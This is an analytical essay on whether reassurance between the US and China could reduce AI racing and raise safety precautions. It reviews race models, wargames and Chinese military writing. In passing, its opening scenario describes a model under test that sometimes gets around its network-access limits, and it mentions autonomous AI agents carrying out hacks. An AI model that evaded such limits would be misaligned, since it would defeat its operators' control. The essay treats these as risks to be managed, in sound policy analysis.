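# Reassurance Between Great Powers and Its Effect on a Rival's AI Safety Choices

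## Reassurance, regime security and AI safety: the basic ideas

Reassurance is the attempt by one state to convince a rival, through words or actions, that it does not intend to attack, dominate or overthrow it. It is usually discussed as a way to avoid war. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, because a government that believes a rival's lead in AI could end its rule has a motive to rush development, which leaves less time to find out whether a system is safe. If reassurance weakened that belief, the government might develop AI more cautiously.

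Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a company in a rival country will deploy, in about six weeks, an AI system far stronger than anything available at home. The government has its own system nearly ready. Its testers are two months into a six-month programme and have found that the model sometimes gets around the limits on its network access, but they do not yet know why. The ministers can finish the tests and deploy about eleven weeks after the rival, or deploy now with the fault unexplained.

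The choice depends heavily on what the ministers think the rival will do with those eleven weeks. If they expect it to sell more software, waiting costs money. If they expect it to break into their communications, turn the public against them and drive them from office, they may lose everything they have by waiting, and a modest chance of an accident seems minor by comparison.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats a moment like this as a separate phase of US-China competition, in which one state is close to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks. The report warns that the phases may blur, because AGI could arrive without a sharp or visible threshold. The ministers would then have to guess the strength of the rival's system as well as its purpose.

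### What the government fears

Regime security is the survival in power of a country's rulers, as distinct from the survival of the country. A foreign power could help bring down a ruling party with leaked secrets and skilful propaganda, and the country would survive with its borders unchanged. Rulers who worry about that outcome get little comfort from a promise to respect their territory. The distinction is easy to miss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The paper is concerned with the survival of countries, although it lists influence operations among the things such AI might make possible.

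The most extreme fear is of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Whether AI could ever confer one is disputed. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could tolerate, and Patell and Guest point out that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite a forthcoming analysis by Coates, which concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by applying it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not always work.

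The ministers have to act before anyone can settle the technical question, so they will act on what they believe about it. That belief could lead them to take preventive action, meaning force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. It could also lead them to cut their own tests short.

### The security dilemma

Suppose the rival has no aggressive aims and wants the new system for its economy and its own defence. The ministers may still be afraid, and their response may frighten the rival. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, even when neither wants conflict.

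Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace the problem to mistrust, meaning uncertainty about the other side's character. A party that prefers peace cannot rule out that its opponent is a type that always acts aggressively. Once either party thinks this likely enough, both act aggressively, even if both would prefer peace. They distinguish mistrust from misperception, which is an imperfect view of what the opponent has done, and from misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about how the opponent has interpreted one's own actions. Their example is House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation. Similarly, a country could see its own large AI deployment as a commercial launch while a rival sees it as preparation for an attack.

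Scholars use the term inconsistently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve it for situations in which each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would too. Some writers also apply it to situations in which each side does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does. Reassurance is clearly useful only in the first kind of situation, because a government that would gain by racing even against a harmless rival has little reason to hold back when it learns that its rival is harmless.

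### Reassurance, deterrence and appeasement

Deterrence uses the threat of retaliation to hold back a party that is tempted to start a conflict. In the example, the rival might warn the ministers that it will respond militarily to any sabotage of its data centres. The warning may well prevent sabotage, but it gives the ministers no reason to finish their tests and may make them more frightened. Reassurance aims to reduce that fear. A state can pursue both policies at once, and to some extent it has to, because a threat of punishment has little effect on a rival that expects to suffer however it behaves.

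Appeasement gives a rival something it wants, such as territory, in the hope that it will then stop asking. Reassurance conveys information about the sender's intentions and need not transfer anything else. Critics may still see it as a concession. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the country that practises it, by making a very damaging war less likely. Restraint here means deciding not to threaten rivals' survival, even if AI gave a country the power to do so. The United States would forgo only the ability to threaten its adversaries' existence.

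That is a good reply when the rival is frightened, but a weaker one when the rival wants to expand. Such a rival may take the same gesture for weakness, and any capability the sender gives up to make its promise believable is then a real loss. Whether a step is reassurance or appeasement therefore depends partly on the rival's aims, which the sender does not know for certain either.

Even if the ministers knew the rival's current intentions perfectly, they would still have grounds to doubt its promises. The rival's leader might call them, promise never to use the new system against them, and mean it. But the promise will be tested only after the system works, and by then the leader, or a successor, may have much to gain from breaking it and little to fear. This is the commitment problem, the difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will later have both the power and a motive to break.

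### Safety precautions taken by a state

A safety precaution is a measure that lowers the risk of AI accidents or loss of control but slows the government that takes it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer direct or stop. The definition includes the slowdown because a government in a race will still repair faults when the repair makes the system more useful. We can judge how much risk it will accept by whether it also takes measures that slow it down.

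A company takes precautions by testing its models and holding them back when the tests go badly. A state can do the same in its own laboratories and armed forces, but where private firms build the strongest systems, it acts mainly by requiring the firms to take precautions. It can also choose not to require them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

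The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in 2026 shows some of the range of precautions states can take. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a further understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Such precautions differ a good deal in how much they slow development. Exchanging test methods takes almost no time, while a rule that no model may go into use until it has passed the tests could add months.

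A precaution that takes time does not always weaken a country's competitive position, however. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on what developers may use, such as computing power or AI systems that automate research, from longer testing of finished models before release. Unlike the limits, longer testing does not slow the growth of capabilities. It may also reduce the US lead only slightly, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models once these are public and would have to wait for them too. The article estimates that this learning is worth six months or somewhat more, though by its own account the evidence is scarce. If the estimate is roughly right, governments may overestimate how much some precautions would weaken their position.

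Export controls on chips do not count as precautions in this sense. They slow a rival down without making anyone test more carefully.

### The chain from fear to caution

The case for reassurance as a route to safer AI is a chain of four claims:

1. The rival believes that the other side's lead in AI threatens its rule.
2. That belief makes it accept more risk of accidents, through shorter tests, thinner oversight or earlier deployment.
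3. A signal from the other side can change the belief.
4. The changed belief leads the rival to take more precautions.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. A government may resent a foreign lead for reasons of trade or prestige without thinking that its own position is in danger. It may fear for its rule and become more careful, because an AI system that escapes control at home would also endanger its rulers. It may discount a promise because a hostile state would make the same one. Or it may believe the promise and hurry anyway, because its companies want revenue and its generals want weapons.

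Evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another. A warmer communiqué shows that diplomats chose warmer words, not that the rival is less afraid. Reducing the rival's fear would be a diplomatic success, but it makes AI safer only if it changes what the rival does, for instance by leading it to complete a test programme. The claim that fear makes governments careless with AI needs particular scrutiny, because writing about reassurance and AI has tended to focus on war. Patell and Guest raise the possibility that threatened governments will develop and deploy AI more recklessly, but only in a footnote, where they say it is not their focus. Researchers study it directly with race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed.

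Beijing and Washington may each hurry because they fear what the other would do with a lead in AI. The American fear is easy to document. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The two governments' fears are not identical, however. These Americans describe losing a lead to an authoritarian competitor, which is a milder fear than that China will remove the US government from power.

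In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that American anxiety about Chinese AI is more psychological than technical. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet the belief that China is about to win persists, and nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. This illustrates the security dilemma, because a lead large enough for Washington to feel safe being careful might convince Beijing that being careful is too dangerous.

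### The AI competition in late 2026

On most measures, the United States leads China in AI by well under a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that tighter rules on chip rental and new obstacles to copying American models could widen the gap to nine months.

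A reader in Beijing may get a different picture from the state press. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. This figure isn't directly comparable to a gap measured in months, because a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Computing power is much less evenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

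A lead of a given length may also be growing more valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the main figure: scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, seven months bring as much progress as thirteen did before. The figure covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

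AI accidents have already happened. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacks by autonomous AI agents in 2026. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down.

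## How fear of a rival's lead reduces safety

The ministers with the half-finished test programme are losing a race, and race models treat decisions like theirs as small mathematical games. These models can show when fear of a rival would reduce safety and when it would make no difference, but governments cannot use them to estimate how likely an accident is, because their numbers do not come from measurements.

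### The enmity model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The other teams' safety levels do not affect the risk, because those teams never build an AI.

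Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model represents fear through enmity, which would be low if the ministers expected the rival to sell software and high if they expected it to drive them from office.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with one ahead by D. The lead is on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 0.3 means that the laggard must give up 0.3 of safety merely to draw level with a leader that has given up none. The result then follows in four steps:

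1. The leader chooses a safety level s.
2. The laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then avoid disaster with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it.
3. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s. The laggard values that outcome at s(1 − e).
4. The laggard therefore holds back if s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

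The leader chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1. Any more caution would let the laggard win, and any less would add risk without improving the leader's position. The results for a lead of 0.3 are as follows.

| Laggard's enmity (e) | How the laggard sees the leader's safe win | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Somewhat worse than its own | 1 | 0% |
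| 0.5 | Half as good as its own | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | As bad as a disaster | 0.3 | 70% |
| 2 | Worse than a disaster | 0.3 | 70% |

The last row uses an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their analysis. Enmity that high describes rulers who would rather risk a disaster than watch a rival succeed. The formula D/e would give them a safety level of 0.15, which is too low because the laggard's own safety cannot fall below zero. Once the leader's safety is just under 0.3, the leader wins even if the laggard abandons every precaution, so the leader has no reason to cut further. Reassurance that halved such rulers' enmity, from e = 2 to e = 1, would therefore not make the race any safer.

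When enmity is below 1, reassurance helps, and much of the benefit goes to the state that gives it. Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's appears in the inequality. The leader takes risks because a frightened laggard would otherwise take even larger ones and win. If the leader could lower the laggard's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's chance of a safe win would rise from 30% to 60%, and it would still come first. In the example, the rival government may be shortening its tests because it expects the frightened ministers to shorten theirs.

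Reassurance can raise safety even if the laggard remains unsure whether the leader is harmless. Suppose the laggard's enmity, e, would be 1 towards an aggressive leader and 0.2 towards a restrained one. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it acts as though e were 0.6, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If new evidence lowers the probability that the leader is aggressive to a quarter, e falls to 0.4 and safety rises to 0.75.

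The first reductions in enmity raise safety the least, however. With the same lead, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.9 raises safety by only about 3 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises safety by 15. A narrow lead limits safety further. At D = 0.1, the leader's safety level can reach only 0.2 even when the laggard's enmity is 0.5.

The model also assumes that the leader knows when the laggard has become less afraid. Without that knowledge, the leader won't slow down. If a government has privately stopped worrying but still talks in public about a struggle for survival, its rival has no reason to finish any tests. Reassurance therefore works only if the side that receives it shows that it is less afraid.

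### When capabilities are hidden

Real governments are unsure how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know neither their own nor their rivals'. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

When two teams each know only their own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), up to 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams gamble. Reassurance still works but has less effect: halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety by a third, where it doubled safety in the earlier example. When neither team knows anything, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster for two teams:

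| Setting | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk wherever there is any. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but whether learning a rival's capability helps depends on the setting. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team wins only if it is weak and its rival happens to be weaker, which is rare if capabilities vary a lot. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams learning that they are nearly level. A state that discloses its capability as a friendly gesture may therefore also show its rival that one more safety shortcut would be enough to win.

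The AI competition probably lies between these cases. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. For example, Epoch AI estimates a seven-month gap, while China Daily gives a figure of 3%.

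The number of competitors also affects the risk. With μ = 1, e = 1 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The United States and China each have several companies near the front, and a promise between the two governments does not reduce competition among those companies.

### Adding luck and time

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which seems unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a score advantage of 0.3 wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and almost always at m = 20. The original model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

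States are generally more careful when luck plays a larger part in the race, because a shortcut that barely improves the odds is not worth much danger. Luck also affects whether openness is safer. It matters less when decisiveness, m, is higher. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early years of a technology and high when developers are improving on something that already works. Frontier AI now looks more like the second case, so the more pessimistic results are arguably the relevant ones.

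Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause an accident. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state controls only part of the total risk, so it gains less from its own caution and takes fewer precautions. In that case, or when the race is very decisive, the risk can come close to its maximum while enmity is still fairly low. A modest reduction from a high level of enmity would then make little difference to the risk. This is a more serious problem for reassurance than anything in the original model, because diplomacy between great powers tends to produce modest reductions.

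In a further variation, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. They base this on research which found that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. Under this assumption, an autocracy cuts more corners on safety, and a democracy racing against it cuts more corners in response. The analogy with war may not hold for AI, because soldiers' deaths rarely endanger an autocrat, whereas an AI system that escaped control at home might.

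*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which states gradually learn to use a technology safely. In each period, they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. The laggard waits when enmity is moderate or when it is too weak to have much chance of winning. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying a technology it does not yet understand, because it would lose if it waited. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

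A medium lead can be the most dangerous position in this model, whereas in the enmity model a larger lead is always safer because safety equals D/e. Here the race can become safer if the laggard catches up, because it could then compete using methods it has mastered. A frightened China whose models are some months behind American ones would fit the description of a capable laggard quite well. The risk would also fall in this model if the United States pulled so far ahead that China gave up, but the American lead would first have to grow a good deal, and China might become more afraid as it fell further behind.

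Greater enmity between states either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged, whereas safety research can sometimes increase it. If research makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, states may deploy it instead of a weaker version that they understand. This is more likely when enmity is low, because highly hostile states would deploy the dangerous version anyway. Reassurance could therefore make partial safety improvements more likely to backfire, although it would still lower the overall risk or leave it unchanged.

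A later paper, *The IAEA Solution*, models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This gives the laggard a reason to hold back even if it still distrusts the leader.

None of the three models that use enmity lets it exceed 1, so none covers the case that matters most for regime security, in which a government would prefer a disaster to its rival winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues cap enmity at 1, as the original paper does. Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1 on the grounds that leaders would prefer a foreign hegemon to the annihilation of both countries. That is reasonable if a disaster means annihilation, but more doubtful if it means a serious accident that the government would survive, because some rulers might choose such an accident over losing power. Luck could also make extreme enmity more damaging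 than the first table suggests, because a laggard with a small chance of winning might abandon its last precautions, while one that is certain to lose gains nothing by doing so.

### How much speed does safety cost?

All these results assume that precautions cost speed. If they cost very little, even a terrified government would gain almost nothing by dropping them.

Whether reassurance is needed at all depends on how much time full precautions would take. The lead D is the gap between the competitors divided by that time. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. If a laggard could save two years by dropping every precaution, seven months is a lead of roughly 0.3, as in the first table. If it could save only one month, the lead is 7, and the leader can be completely safe however frightened the laggard is.

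Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues that the cost of safety regulation is tiny. It considers the most discussed American safety bills of the preceding year, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which was already law. These bills mainly require large companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two non-profits that already run such tests have estimated budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. The essay assumes a large company would spend $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training a future model might cost. People at AI companies told its author that the true figure was probably ten times higher, or 1%, mostly because of complexity, staffing and delay. Outside audits and location checks on chips might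 add another 1%.

The essay estimates that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules used up 2% of American computing power, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 9.8. Assuming lead time grows with the logarithm of computing power, the lead would shrink by three to six days. Decisions about chip exports matter far more. The essay cites projections that the United States would add 10 to 30 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. Safety rules might also help the American side, since rules that require companies to protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies.

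This argument is convincing about the bills it examines, but it does not settle how much time adequate safety would take. The ministers in the example have already paid for their tests but lack the four months needed to finish them. That delay is large compared with an average lead of seven months, and it would not appear in a budget. Longer testing before release may reduce a leader's advantage less than it appears to, since ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that rivals who learn from the leader's released models would have to wait too. But the ministers are behind, so this would not help them. Astral Codex Ten itself accepts that stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China solves its chip shortage.

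At the other extreme, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think it could take decades of dedicated research to become justifiably confident that frontier AI will not cause a catastrophe. If full safety took twenty years, a seven-month lead would equal about 0.03 on the model's scale. A leader facing a laggard with an enmity of 1 could then reach only 3% of full safety, and no realistic amount of reassurance would lower the laggard's enmity enough to fix that. Barnett and Scher conclude that countries need a coordinated halt.

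Reassurance matters most between these extremes, when adequate precautions take months or a few years. The tests in the example fall in that range. Nobody has measured how much time such precautions take a leading developer, so the argument depends on a plausible guess about the most important number in the model.

Governments also act on their estimates of how much safety measures slow AI development, and those estimates may be too high. Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in both safety practices and regulation, and they quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". If officials are removing rules that would have delayed development by a few days, correcting their estimates might improve safety more than any reassurance from Beijing.

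### Simulated races

In the models, a frightened laggard can respond only by cutting its own precautions. Players in a role-play exercise have more options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the development of advanced AI. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours of play.

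In the standard design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Most games had 8 to 12 participants. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree. Teams can keep their moves secret, and all of them commit to their moves before the facilitator works out what happens. If a team develops AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, a dice roll determines whether its system is safe.

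The teams tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was behind often took military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Teams also commonly stole research secrets and model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system). Gruetzemacher and colleagues report neglect of safety mainly among the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work. Companies race one another for many reasons besides fear of a foreign government.

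The games therefore support the claim that fear leads to preventive action better than the claim that it leads to fewer precautions. They also suggest that a leader's carelessness may cause fear in a rival, since the opposing state sometimes attacked when the leading companies in one country neglected safety. Visible precautions might therefore be reassuring.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each had its own dice roll, and a single failure was enough to spoil the outcome. This is closer to the more dangerous version of the models, in which the loser can also cause an accident. Negotiations also tended to begin too late. Agreements reached under time pressure usually failed to satisfy both states, and one side often broke them in the closing minutes. The facilitators came to see an agreement that assured the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic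 governments as critical to success, a view they had not started with. This is close to recommending that states reassure rivals about regime security.

These games are still weak evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they exchanged lessons along the way, so their opinions are not independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers also built part of the race into the rules, under which companies pull ahead and create problems unless governments act early. They designed the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risk, and most of the players already worked on AI, were training to do so or knew more about it than the public.

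More importantly, no facilitator varied whether a group's rival had made a believable promise, so there is no way to compare the precautions players take with and without reassurance. The games are therefore useful mainly for revealing moves that the models leave out, such as theft and military force.

The games are an even poorer guide to how the Chinese leadership would behave. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and 8 entirely online, and none of the others took place in China. The players representing China's leaders had to imagine those leaders' fears and did not risk losing power themselves.

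## Whether Beijing sees American AI leadership as a threat to its rule

The race models represent what China's leaders fear as a single number, but the evidence about those fears is patchy. The leaders rarely take questions from foreign researchers, and the Politburo, the small group that runs the Communist Party, publishes only summaries of its meetings. Outsiders rely on speeches, Party and military texts, the work of Chinese scholars, and what the government does.

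These sources show clearly that many Chinese officials and officers worry about falling behind the United States in AI. The evidence that China's leaders expect American AI to end Party rule is much weaker. "Falling behind" could mean losing a war, losing access to technology or losing power, and a promise that eases one of these fears may not ease the others.

### An old fear of subversion

The Party has long believed that Western governments want to change its political system without going to war. It calls this "peaceful evolution", a phrase it traces to speeches in the 1950s by John Foster Dulles, then the American secretary of state. In November 1989, as communist governments were collapsing in Eastern Europe, Deng Xiaoping told a foreign visitor that the West was waging a world war without gunsmoke to turn socialist countries capitalist.

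The Party also came to fear "colour revolutions", like the mass protests that removed governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. It saw Western involvement in those protests. A 2013 Party directive, known as Document No. 9, listed constitutional democracy, civil society and Western-style journalism among the ideas officials should resist. In 2022, Xi Jinping urged the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia, to guard against outside attempts to start colour revolutions. He has also told officials that the Party cannot stay in power for long unless it masters the internet.

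A government with these worries has reason to fear a foreign AI system that could produce persuasive propaganda on a huge scale or read its officials' messages, but the history doesn't establish that Beijing sees American AI this way. Its fear of foreign subversion is decades older than modern AI, and blaming such subversion helps it justify censorship and arrests at home. Xi's speeches are good evidence of how he wants officials to think, which matters because their careers depend on following him, but weaker evidence of what he privately expects. Beijing also keeps American chatbots off the Chinese market, so persuasive American AI would have to get past China's controls before it could influence the public there.

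When Chinese leaders discuss AI specifically, they mostly describe a competition between countries. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* quotes a 2017 Chinese text that calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and a means of protecting national security. Williams (2025), writing from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, quotes Xi calling the technological contest the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". Neither phrase mentions the survival of the Party.

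### How the military read AlphaGo

The best-documented Chinese reaction to a foreign AI system was to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. In a 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao examined the Chinese military's response using more than 11,000 of its publications. Xiao applied the synthetic control method, which uses a weighted mix of comparable cases to estimate what would have happened without an event. Military publications on AI rose significantly above that estimate after AlphaGo's release.

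Xiao also found in the texts that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao concludes that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American owner, and it had built a program to play Go. If the researchers saw even that as a measure of US state power, they are likely to see the release of a powerful commercial model the same way. An American president who promised restraint would then also have to explain what American companies were doing.

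The study is better evidence of attention than of fear, because officers also publish more on a subject when it interests them, when their superiors ask for it or when there is money for it. Other events also pushed the Chinese military towards AI in the same period. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) cites the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of late 2014, which Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military advantage, and two White House reports on AI in 2016. China's national AI plan followed in July 2017. It is hard to separate the effect of one Go match from the effects of these other events.

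Zeng's own evidence comes closer to showing fear. He collected every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, 140 in all from 1988 to 2022. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. American success in AI is a main source of anxiety in these articles, and they discuss catching up with the United States far more than overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng of the military's National Defence University thought China could make up lost ground in mechanised and networked warfare over time, but that AI was different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might come first.

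In 2016, Hu was already describing something close to a decisive advantage, but he meant defeat in war, not a foreign power turning the public against the Party. Zeng cautions that the articles do not represent the military's official position. His search would also have favoured enthusiasts, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. An engineer at a state defence company also has a professional interest in warning that China urgently needs more military AI research.

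A few of these writers were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, covers 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts describe China's difficulties in developing and using military AI. Knowing about these problems could make officers more careful with new systems, or more anxious about losing time.

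Zeng also finds that the Chinese military closely imitates the United States. He sees this as an opportunity, because the military might adopt American safety practices as well as weapons concepts. American caution could then make China more careful even if Beijing remained just as afraid.

### A sudden defeat or a long contest

A government that expects one decisive moment has much more reason to cut tests short than one that expects decades of competition. Mazarr reports in the 2026 RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. According to most of the accounts he draws on, they expect a gradual contest in which applying AI and spreading it through the economy matter as much as having the best model. They also think that open models, though less powerful, will help China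 win users around the world.

Mazarr is summarising other people's reports, mostly about experts, whose views may differ from the leadership's secret assessments. His proposed strategy also depends on both sides expecting gradual change. But Chinese policy gives his account some independent support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as a technology whose development paths China will "explore".

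The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. This is stronger evidence than a speech, because pooling computing power would be expensive and hard to hide completely. A leadership convinced that the first country to build AGI would rule the world would presumably have tried it. Rendall and colleagues similarly do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Still, China's behaviour also reflects its limited means. It has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and a government that cannot win a race for scale may choose to compete in applications however much it fears losing.

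Johnson (2025) argues instead, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, that AGI is a top priority within the Party's increasingly centralised system of technology planning, citing the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, also gave AGI a full page in January 2025, in an article that *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) introduces to English readers. But the Beijing institute is weak evidence of an American-style race to AGI. Transformer notes that its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks true AGI will need to interact with the physical world.

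CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded in August 2026 that it was a messy mixture of them all. It found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. This view seems the most defensible, and it suggests that China's rulers do not currently have the extreme fear assumed in the race models, in which rulers would rather risk disaster than see a rival succeed. Mazarr allows that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change Chinese thinking, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could do the same.

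Some Americans also expect a long contest. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI and found that they often saw the adoption of AI by armed forces and institutions as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Chinese leaders do not give outsiders such interviews, so this comparison relies on frank conversations for the American view and official documents for the Chinese one.

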